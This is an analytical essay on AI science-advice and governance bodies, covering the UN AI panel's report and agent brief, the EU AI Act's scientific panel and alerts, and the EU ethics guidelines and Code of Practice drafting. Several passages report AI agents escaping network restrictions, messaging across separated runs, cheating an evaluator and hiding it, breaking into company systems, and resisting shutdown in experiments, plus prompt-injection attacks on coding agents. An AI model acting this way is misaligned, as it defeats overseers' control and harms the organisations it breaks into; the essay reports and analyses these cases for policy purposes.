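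The members wrote the report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. Nine rapporteurs from UN bodies and three drafting staff from the United Nations University helped them. To protect the panel's independence, the drafting staff answered to its members on content and to the university only on administrative matters. The panel presents the report as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts, whereas the IPCC does most of that consultation before publication.

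The haste led to some errors. According to the summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. But according to the chapter on the economy, about 60% of American workers in 2018 held kinds of job that had not existed in 1940. The summary gives a different year and leaves out the country, an omission that matters in a report for 193 governments. A round of outside review would probably have caught these errors.

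The panel's evidence rules are also looser than the IPCC's. Its report cites many preprints, which have not been peer reviewed, and pages by AI companies. To show how good frontier models have become at finding software flaws, it cites Anthropic and Mozilla, which used Anthropic's Mythos model on the Firefox browser. Mozilla fixed 20 or 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Waiting for a journal to publish those numbers would make little sense. But the panel itself complains that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, and an assessment without new experiments also depends on what developers disclose.

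Panel members did not have to endorse every point, and the report uses the phrase "broad consensus". It handles disagreement best in economics, where it gives the competing estimates. Conservative forecasts put AI's contribution to productivity growth at under 1% over ten years, while others project total output 5% to 7% higher over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The panel adds that experts disagree more about how labour markets will absorb AI than about whether it will advance, which can help finance ministries decide what to monitor.

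The panel is less careful when it explains why two studies differ. In the American study, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while the Danish study showed almost no effect. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the American figure covers only the youngest workers, so part of the gap could come from which workers each study counted.

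### Geneva and the first thematic brief

Governments had five days to read the report before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva on 6 July. All UN member states can take part in this forum, along with companies, academics and civil society groups. The United Nations stresses that the forum is not a regulatory body, so the report could influence the discussion there, but the meeting could not produce rules.

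UN Secretary-General António Guterres tried to give it more force at the launch by telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Tucker and colleagues were less enthusiastic, and complained about disclosure and dissent.

The dialogue gives governments some influence over the panel, which has promised to take the dialogue's outcomes into account and to accept new tasks from member states. Governments can therefore request topics but cannot edit what the scientists write about them. The next session will be in New York in May 2027, according to Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*. CADE, which follows digital policy, describes the July text as the forerunner of a full annual report.

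The panel published again before the annual report, releasing its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September. It covers AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. No human directed the individual steps. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

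The brief combines the two companies' disclosures with an investigation by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and with wider research. It argues that greater capability makes some failures worse. If a system makes mistakes because it lacks knowledge, better training usually helps. But if it is pursuing a goal its users did not intend, better planning helps it reach that goal and hide what it is doing.

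The panel separates what happened from what might happen with more capable agents. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, and says that stopping this incident does not show that people could stop the next one. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reported that Bengio made the same distinction at the launch event, between what scientists know and what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", where experts still disagree. Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful".

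The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), was more dramatic than its brief, saying that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". A passage from the brief in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* lists the layers that failed (network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response) and concludes that developers need to combine several layers. The article's headline used the press release's word, "unraveling". People who heard about the brief only from the news probably thought the panel was more certain than it was.

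### Two ways of describing unreliable safeguards

In February 2026, Bengio's team wrote that technical safeguards were improving but still had significant limitations. Getting harmful answers out of a model had become harder, but users could still sometimes do it by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. The team judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a loss-of-control risk, though they were improving in relevant areas.

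Five months later, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking". It saw no scientific guarantee that agents would follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes did not. The panel also rated developers' ability to prevent misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient" even for models that a company keeps to itself, where it has the most control.

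These findings are compatible, partly because refusing a harmful request and keeping control of an agent that works alone for hours require different safeguards. A safeguard can also improve every year without becoming reliable. But an official who read only the February report might think the problem was shrinking, while one who read only the July report might think nobody had made any progress.

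Neither group uses anything like the IPCC's scale. The UN panel's statement about guarantees is hard to disprove, since scientists can't guarantee the behaviour of most complex software. Failure rates would be more useful, but the ones the two groups have published are hard to compare. In November 2025, Bengio's team reported that skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. The UN panel reported that attackers who planted hidden instructions in material that coding agents read could make them run harmful commands up to 84% of the time. Because the first figure is for success within ten tries and the second is the worst result for single tries, readers can't tell from them whether safeguards got better or worse in between. IPCC authors would have had to explain the difference or leave out one of the figures.

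Bengio's team discusses gaps in the evidence risk by risk. The UN panel gives examples in a final chapter on areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, such as how much AI raises the danger of a deliberate pandemic and whether AI rules are effective. Safeguards are not on this list, so the panel presumably considers their unreliability well established.

The agreement between the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel is weaker evidence for this view than agreement between two independent groups would be. Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the panel, and the panel repeatedly cites the report as evidence.

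Experts could not assign a full set of IPCC probabilities to something like loss of control, because there is no record of past cases to count. Both AI groups could still adopt the IPCC's confidence scale now, since it only requires them to state how much evidence they have and how far it agrees. A minister could then tell a finding based on dozens of experiments from one based on a company's blog post.

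### Do the reports age faster than anyone can write them?

The IPCC can take years over a report because the physics of the climate doesn't change in the meantime, but AI does change in that time. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become three to eight times as long between one annual report and the next.

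Some numbers went out of date faster than that. The February report counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, and by July the UN panel wrote that over a billion people were using conversational AI. More seriously, the panel's July summary took its example of systems breaking safety instructions to avoid being shut down from laboratory experiments, although OpenAI's agents had been getting around real restrictions since May. Within twelve weeks, the panel was writing about a case outside the laboratory.

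Panels can publish more often to keep up with new evidence. Bengio's team issued two short updates between its annual editions, one on capabilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards and risk management in November. The UN panel produced its brief about two months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and it plans to replace the brief with new versions as evidence comes in. But publishing faster leaves less time for checking. The brief came out as an "advance unedited version", and the climate panel would never release a summary in that state.

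Explanations of risk stay useful longer than benchmark scores. Two warnings that did not depend on the latest benchmark illustrate this. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Bengio said the main new risk came from agents that run for long periods, hold credentials, use the internet and interact with one another, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). The incident that began in May had all of these features. In its July report, the UN panel warned that tests of single agents cannot reveal the risks that emerge when many agents interact. OpenAI's agents were already passing messages to one another when the report appeared.

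Authors can also tell readers which way an old result is likely to be wrong. The UN panel did this with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but did worse on eight-hour tasks. Models had improved since those tests, so the panel called the results "a floor, not a ceiling". A similar note on every dated figure would answer most of the objection.

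### Can governments just ignore advice that prescribes nothing?

The UN panel has to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", a formula the IPCC also uses. It can describe what a policy would probably do, but it can't tell governments to adopt it. Critics can fairly object that this lets a government praise the science without changing its policies.

But governments can also ignore recommendations. Even line-by-line approval commits them to little. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

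Avoiding recommendations also helps people from rival states work on one text. The UN panel has members from China, Russia and the United States, and they can agree that safeguards are unreliable without agreeing on who should regulate AI. If the panel had proposed, for example, an international licence for frontier models, it would probably have lost some members or much of its support in the General Assembly.

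On the day the thematic brief came out, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human direction and control, dpa-AFX reported. Guterres noted a call to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The brief can't have prompted a declaration made the same day, but governments that want such an institution can now cite the brief when they call for one.

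The panel does not always keep to its own rule. In its preliminary report, it says that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies build safer systems. It also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between AI developers, states and scientists, which is slightly awkward because the panel is itself a UN body. Line-by-line approval might well have removed both statements. The thematic brief follows the rule more closely. It describes how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle dangerous systems and presents these approaches as options, much as the Office of Technology Assessment did in its work.

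The objection is strongest in the countries where the AI companies are based. By the panel's figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and its government voted against appointing the panel's members. The panel's findings are more immediately useful to countries that buy American models and cannot test them, because they can at least ask a supplier what it has done about the failures the panel describes.

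## What can a panel with legal powers do?

Governments don't have to act on the UN panel's findings or explain why they haven't, but the European Commission has a little less freedom with its own scientific panel. Under the AI Act, the scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert, which is a formal, reasoned warning about a particular model, and the Office must act on the alert or close it within two weeks. The panel is still an advisory body because it cannot order a company to do anything, but its advice can legally oblige the Commission to respond.

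### Which models count

Most of the panel's work concerns general-purpose models with systemic risk. In the AI Act, systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the most capable models and significantly affects the EU market. The definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These effects must also be able to spread widely, for example through products that other companies build on the model. Developers have to address risks such as biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI acting outside human control, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

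Officials can't measure such a risk directly, so the Act starts with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations (ten trillion trillion) has systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, using criteria such as its size, training data and number of users. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the developer of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

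Outsiders can estimate training compute with a rule of thumb: multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, then by six. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. That model could easily be as dangerous as one just above the threshold, and a small, efficient model could be more dangerous than either. The Commission therefore needs people who can advise it on classification.

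This advice goes to the AI Office. Every reference to the Office in the Act means the Commission, according to a rule quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90*. An Office ruling on an alert is therefore a decision by the EU's executive, which also negotiates trade with the United States and wants European companies to adopt AI.

### From suspicion to decision

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect either that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, for instance because its developer crossed the compute threshold without telling anyone. "Reason to suspect" is a fairly low standard of proof. But the risk has to be concrete and belong to a particular model, so the panel could not use an alert to say, as the UN panel did in its September brief,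 that AI agents in general are becoming hard to control.

Any member can start work on an alert at any time without asking the Commission. Companies, campaigners and national authorities can't send one themselves, so they would have to persuade a member to start one. The alert then needs a simple majority of the panel's 60 members, so it fails if 30 vote in favour and nobody votes against. The panel's rules of procedure must cover voting by silence, in which a proposal passes unless members object by a deadline. If the panel may use this method for alerts, members who are too busy to vote will be much less of an obstacle.

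An alert must name a point of contact at the developer, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. Members can add information they have gathered themselves. They send the alert through a secure interface, which also lets them correct or withdraw it later.

The AI Office has two weeks from the day it receives a complete alert to decide whether to act. It can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the alert then counts as incomplete until the panel answers. If the Office wants to act, it must first inform the AI Board, where the member states are represented. It can demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model or ask the developer to take measures such as reducing a risk. In the most serious cases, companies face large fines or a ban, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express. The panel's secretariat then chooses a rapporteur and two contributors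 from among the members to advise on the case.

The Office may also do nothing. Article 90 allows the Commission to use its powers after an alert but does not require it to. Under its own rules for the panel, the Commission does not have to give reasons for closing an alert or tell the Board that it has closed one. It does have to give reasons for refusing a panel request for information, which is a smaller matter. Panel members would know that an alert had been closed, but they have signed confidentiality declarations and might be unable to explain in public what worried them.

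It makes sense to keep an alert secret at first, because it may describe a weakness that criminals could use or a suspicion that turns out to be wrong. But neither reason justifies closing an alert without explanation. A short published statement, without the technical details, would let outsiders judge whether the Office had taken its advisers seriously.

### A hypothetical alert

Suppose on 1 March 2027 a university team publishes evidence that Heron, an imaginary model on sale in the EU, can break into a widely used hospital records system without human help. The developer has never told the Commission that Heron passed the compute threshold. But it has said that Heron has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which works out to about 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

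Four panel members draft an alert that uses both grounds. They would like to see the developer's own security tests, but getting them could take weeks, so they rely on the university's paper. The alert passes on 15 March with 34 votes, three more than it needs. Nine members oppose it and 17 do not vote.

The AI Office receives the alert on 16 March and has two weeks, until 30 March, to decide. On 26 March it asks the members how the university team ran its tests. They need until 9 April to find out, and the two weeks start again from that date. On 23 April, after informing the Board, the Office demands Heron's documentation and test results.

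Fifty-three days have passed since the paper appeared. Heron has been on sale the whole time, because an alert does not suspend a model and officials have so far only sent a letter. The officials could next test Heron themselves, and the Commission could designate it as a model with systemic risk, which would impose the extra duties on its developer. The process could be faster, since two weeks is a maximum, or much slower, since the rules do not limit how often the Office may ask the panel for more information.

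### The panel's other powers

Asking for evidence takes fewer votes than sending an alert. A rapporteur backed by one third of the members (20 of the 60) can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. The request must show that the rapporteur can't do the task without the information and is asking for no more than the task requires. The AI Office then has two weeks to weigh the request against the developer's interest in protecting trade secrets.

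If the Office agrees to a rapporteur's request for documents, only the rapporteur and the two contributors may read what the developer sends, and only for a limited time. This protects trade secrets, but when a confidential document is the best evidence against a model, at least 28 of the 31 members who must vote for the alert will not have seen it. Only an officially appointed rapporteur can make the request, so members who start an alert on their own initiative may have no way of getting documents.

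If as few as three members want a hearing with companies, campaigners or other interested parties, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise one. The secretariat must then publish the participants and conclusions, but the rules do not require the session to be public or oblige anyone to attend. A hearing could still be useful when the panel suspects a problem but lacks the votes for an alert, because the published conclusions would put the concern on record.

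The Commission may also appoint panel members to evaluate models on its behalf. The European Commission's *Article 92* explains that the Commission can request access to a model through an API (the interface that other software uses to send the model requests) or to its source code. If the evaluation could bias an expert's other work for the panel, the Commission must take the expert off that other work. Evaluating models is probably the panel's most valuable power in the long run, because it would let independent experts produce evidence instead of weighing what developers chose to publish.

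The panel also helps develop benchmarks and other methods for judging what models can do. National authorities that enforce the Act can ask for its help, though their requests go through the AI Office, which can refuse them.

### The first six months

The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, two months before the AI Office could enforce the rules. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Their first big subject came in late July, when Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had hacked into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Days earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Both companies had told the Commission before they told the public.

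The two companies also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Constantin could not verify the report. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the matter as an investigation of both companies.

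On 9 October the Commission called a special meeting of the panel to discuss these losses of control. The members also talked about whether people can still monitor what models do, and about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told them that the first requests for information had gone to the providers of the most advanced models around the world. One question was whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot escape.

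Virkkunen told the Polish broadcaster TVN24 that about ten companies received questions about safety and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data (*Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, "The European Union wants to tighten supervision of artificial intelligence"). Chinese companies were among those questioned. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluators should test a model because, she said, the models had become so advanced that they were getting harder to assess.

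After the October meeting, the panel contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. The European Commission published the main points of the requests in November. It had asked the companies to report every instance in which a model breached containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security practices. Asking for every instance was a good idea, since companies might otherwise discuss only the cases that journalists already knew about.

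It is hard to tell how much of this came from the panel, because the Commission did not identify the panel's questions and officials could have thought of some of them without help. The panel seems to have contributed informally to requests that the Office was preparing anyway, so the panel did not need the support of 20 members. But the rules provide for panel members to read a company's answers only when the panel has formally asked for the information. Its experts may therefore have helped write questions without the right to see the replies.

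The panel held its second regular meeting, and its first in person, on 23 November, almost six months after its appointment. Officials reported on their enforcement work and invited the members to propose topics. In the afternoon, the members discussed the scope of their first work in five areas: evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and other social risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

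There is no public sign that the panel has sent a qualified alert. The Commission mentioned none in its account of the November meeting or on the panel's page. The panel could have sent one without it being made public, because the secretariat isn't explicitly required to publish alerts. But the panel had little reason to send one about OpenAI or Anthropic. The Commission knew about the incidents before the public did and was already using its power to demand information, which doesn't require an alert. An alert will be more useful when the members notice something that officials have missed or would rather not pursue.

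### Three EU bodies without these powers

The Commission appointed the Advisory Forum, a stakeholder body, on the same day as the panel. It chose the forum's 174 members from more than 700 applicants across companies, universities and civil society. Five organisations hold permanent seats: the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity, and three bodies that write technical standards. The forum covers the whole AI Act and gives opinions when the Commission or the Board asks for them, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*. It cannot send alerts or ask the Commission to demand a company's documents.

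The forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). It started late. The Commission stopped taking applications in September 2025, and seven months later civil society groups and researchers complained in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* that they still did not know who had been selected. The forum first met on 19 June 2026, according to the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA, 2026).

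Campaigners are also unhappy with the forum's balance. *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*, by ECNL, a European centre for non-profit law, reports that 36 of the 174 members, about a fifth, are non-profit organisations. The Act requires balanced representation, and ECNL doubts that a fifth of the seats is enough for groups that speak for rights and the public interest. Their small share will matter more if the forum votes on a single opinion, which may leave out minority views, than if it publishes each group's views.

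The Commission also has advisers whose work is not limited to AI. On 16 November 2026 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors published a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argued that traditional guard rails were no longer sufficient and that the EU should not compromise its existing laws. The argument about existing laws was pointed, because the EU had already delayed parts of the AI Act.

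The advisers thought that highly autonomous systems, and uses that would be hard to reverse, needed stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards. They did not ask for a general slowdown, and thought lower-risk uses could spread quickly. They also wanted the EU to learn from near misses as well as accidents, and to build up its own ability to evaluate AI so that it would depend less on the companies and countries that develop the technology.

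The Commission does not have to answer this statement. But the advisers could discuss things that do not fit into an alert, such as whether the law is strict enough and how fast companies should deploy AI. The panel can make the Commission look at one model, while the chief scientists and ethicists can tell it that its whole approach needs to change. Their statement is probably more useful to a member of the European Parliament who wants to resist further delays, and an alert to an official who wants permission to open a case.

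### What limits the panel

The Commission makes the final decision whenever the panel uses its powers, and it has reasons to be cautious. An EU official told AFP anonymously that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies because Europe depends on American technology. An alert does not remove this pressure, but it makes inaction a little more awkward, since at least 31 independent experts will know that they warned the Office and that it did not act.

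The Office also needs people to follow up on what the experts find. Unless it hires more, a productive panel could give officials more warnings than they can investigate. The Office added 38 staff before enforcement began, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. But its team for the most powerful models is smaller than the panel, whose members have other jobs. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, wants the Commission to give the Office more technical staff, political backing and operational independence.

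Legal powers have not brought quick access to models either. When Anthropic's Mythos appeared, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of its cyber capabilities within six days, while the EU waited months for access. The institute relied on Anthropic's goodwill, which the company could withdraw. The EU AI Act Newsletter summarised an argument by an analyst named Farrell, who recommends combining British technical expertise with the EU's legal powers and strengthening the scientific panel. That seems sensible, because a right to test a model is much less useful if the results arrive after its successor is on sale.

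It is also disputed whether the AI Act covers models that a company is still testing. Benifei and three other lawmakers argue that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development, and Constantin reported that lawyers make a similar point. But Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened in testing and training, so they may settle the question. If the lawyers are right, the panel could identify a dangerous model during testing, but its alert could not lead to action until the model was released.

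## What happens when experts and companies draft rules together?

The EU's scientific panel can warn the European Commission about a model, but it does not write the rules developers must follow. The Commission has twice given that work to outside advisers. In 2018 it set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI, where people from industry held half the seats. They wrote ethics guidelines with academics and campaigners. In 2024 it appointed 13 independent experts to write a code of practice for general-purpose models, and companies could only comment on the drafts.

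Companies won softer wording both times. But the code matters more to developers than the guidelines did, because a company that ignores it must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

### Half the seats for industry

The High-Level Expert Group had 52 members and nine months to write its guidelines. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reports that 23 members came from companies such as Google, Nokia, Airbus and IBM, and that lobby associations raised industry's total to 26. Consumer and civil rights organisations had ten seats, and only four members were ethicists. The German software company SAP was in effect represented three times, by its own AI expert, by the lobby association DIGITALEUROPE and by the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

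Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, defends this mix. She coordinated the group for the Commission, so she knows the process well but is not a neutral witness. She points out that the guidelines were voluntary and that companies would have to apply them. The group also had to seek consensus before it could vote, so she thinks no bloc could impose its opinions. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissent instead, but nobody did.

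Consensus protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also lets any member block strong wording by continuing to object, since everyone must agree to keep it.

The group published a draft in December 2018, received comments from more than 500 people and released the final version on 8 April 2019. It set seven requirements for "trustworthy AI":

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
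- privacy and data governance
- transparency, including the ability to explain a system's decisions
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental wellbeing
- accountability, including audits and ways for people to obtain redress

For each requirement, the group wrote questions that developers could ask about their own systems. It had hoped to test the questions on a few real uses before publishing them, but did not have time before the deadline.

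### The dispute over red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the task of defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops, they produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

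Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the industry members then pushed to remove the term from the whole document. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, gave a similar account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, who declined to comment. The final guidelines describe such uses as "critical concerns" and contain neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable".

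In slides for an event at the European Parliament that March, Metzinger (2019) called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated". He also accused companies of "ethics washing", meaning debating ethics to delay or prevent laws. But he still thought the guidelines were the best in the world. In an opinion piece excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called them a compromise he was not proud of and said the United States and China had nothing comparable.

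Smuha answers the charge of ethics washing by noting that the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines and that an expert group can't make law. In June 2019 the same group published policy recommendations that called for exploring binding rules, including compulsory audits for systems with a significant impact on people's lives. The Commission had welcomed the guidelines on the day they came out. Bonefeld-Dahl, in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), called them a breakthrough because members with such different backgrounds had produced them.

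The guidelines are also stricter than the missing words suggest. Smuha quotes a passage that treats some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute. If developers can find no ethically acceptable trade-off, their system "should not proceed in that form". Metzinger's slides mention this idea too. The group therefore kept the principle that some things are off limits but dropped the list of them. This makes a big difference to a company selling a scoring system to a city government, because the company can decide for itself that its trade-offs are acceptable.

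Academics as well as industry pressed for deletions. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as systems so intelligent that they become independent of people. Two other academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. The group reduced it to a footnote, which recorded that many members considered such risks unrealistic. Smuha recalls that the argument went on until the last hour of the last meeting, and that opinions often did not divide by stakeholder group. Dignum later co-wrote the Umeå critique, which objected to the space the UN panel's report gave to catastrophic risk.

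### What reappeared in the AI Act

Legislators were more receptive to the red lines than the group had been. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, eight of which the EU has banned since February 2025. Some closely resemble proposals that the group had declined to call red lines.

| Red line proposed in the group | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Banned as "social scoring" |
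| Automated identification by face | Police use in real time in public places banned, with exceptions; untargeted scraping of face images banned |
| AI systems that operate in disguise | No general ban, but a duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI; harmful manipulation and deception banned |
| Research on autonomous weapons | Outside the Act, which does not cover military uses |

The seven requirements also reappeared in the Act, whose preamble names the guidelines and repeats the requirements as non-binding principles. Several became legal duties for developers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications. These developers must provide for human oversight, good data governance, accuracy and robustness. The group had also recommended regulating AI according to risk, as reported in Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial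 intelligence*, and the Act sorts systems into four levels of risk.

The bans took years to become law, and the experts did not expect them to. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper setting out its plans for regulation. Two ethicists from the expert group complained in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. By the time the Act passed, many others were asking for the same bans, so the group can't claim sole credit. The group had also settled its text by consensus, whereas a majority in the European Parliament could pass a ban over its opponents' objections.

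### Thirteen independent drafters

The AI Act already required developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but it gave little detail about how. The Code of Practice was supposed to supply that detail.

The AI Office chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) describes how they divided the work among four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with models that pose systemic risk, covering how to assess the risk, how to reduce it by technical means and how a company should govern it. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, led the group on technical measures.

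Close to 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society took part in drafting the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The chairs received 427 submissions before they began and 354 on the first draft, but had little time to read them. *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a participant's chronology, dates the first draft to 14 November 2024 and the second to 19 December. The third followed on 11 March 2025. In the second draft, the chairs admitted that some passages might be unchanged only because they had not got to them yet. The final code came out on 10 July, after the legal deadline of 2 May.

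### Outside testing, draft by draft

The second draft includes notes on what the chairs changed and who asked for the changes, which help trace the rule on outside testing. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, called this rule arguably the most contentious measure in the code.

The first draft required signatories to "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of any model with systemic risk. The AI Office or an outside organisation could do the testing. The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* pointed out that this went further than the Act, whose preamble refers to "internal or independent external testing". A developer could read that wording as permission to do all the testing itself.

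Five weeks later, the chairs narrowed the rule. Developers would need outside assessors for a particular risk only if they could not show that the model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if their own staff lacked the necessary expertise or information. Developers who made an honest effort to find a qualified assessor and failed could use their own tests and explain why.

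The chairs' note shows which objections they were trying to meet. Developers had complained that qualified testers were still scarce and that outside testing could be unnecessary and onerous. They also feared that they would eventually need approval before releasing a model. Other participants wanted mandatory testing before any release. To ease the developers' fear, the chairs made the results due only when the model went on sale. Developers could also reject an assessor's conclusions if they recorded their disagreement.

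Microsoft wanted the chairs to go further. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (Microsoft, 2025), it objected to a separate rule on testing after release that would give outside evaluators engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access to models. The company preferred arrangements such as bug bounties, which pay people who report flaws. It sent the paper to the German economy ministry on 10 February 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), an entry in Germany's public lobbying register. Writing to a national ministry made sense because member states sit on the AI Board, which had to approve the code.

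Soder and Oueslati argued the opposite after the third draft. People who test general-purpose models can largely choose their own methods, so a company that tests its own model can choose easy tests. EU law already requires outside assessment of syringes and boilers. They proposed making outside assessment the default for AI models too, exempting only developers who had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. In a second paper that April, Microsoft still wanted the code to say clearly that outside assessment was voluntary.

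The final text did not adopt Microsoft's position on this. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it requires independent external evaluators to test models unless the developer can show either that its model is "similarly safe" to one whose compliance is already established or that it could not find a qualified evaluator.

The first exemption is reasonable. If a company releases a cheaper version of a model that outsiders have tested, and the two perform about equally on benchmarks, a second round of tests would probably reveal little. A company whose new model was much better at breaking into computer systems would find it hard to use this exemption. The second exemption is riskier, because it rewards a developer for not finding outside testers. Officials will need to check how hard the developer looked.

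Developers had more success in getting numbers removed. The second draft included performance indicators, such as giving outside assessors access to a released model within 30 days of a formal request. Microsoft called many of the commitments overly prescriptive and asked for an approach based on outcomes. LexisNexis (2025) reported that the third draft dropped the indicators and gave developers more freedom to choose their methods. That flexibility has some merit because testing methods change every few months. But without a deadline such as 30 days, a developer can keep an assessor waiting and still claim to have cooperated.

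### Discrimination leaves the mandatory list

The list of systemic risks determines what developers must look for. In the second draft, the chairs split it into a mandatory list and a weaker category of additional risks to consider. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German campaign group LobbyControl, drew on confidential lobby papers and interviews with insiders. It found that Google and Microsoft had both asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved to the optional category.

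The third draft changed the rules so that developers had to examine discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Dinah van der Geest of the free-speech organisation Article 19 objected that the developers themselves would decide what was foreseeable.

The sequence of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that the lobbying worked. The chairs could also have had a legal reason, since the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a weak model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a strong one. But the Act's definition also covers effects on fundamental rights, so the chairs did not have to read it so narrowly.

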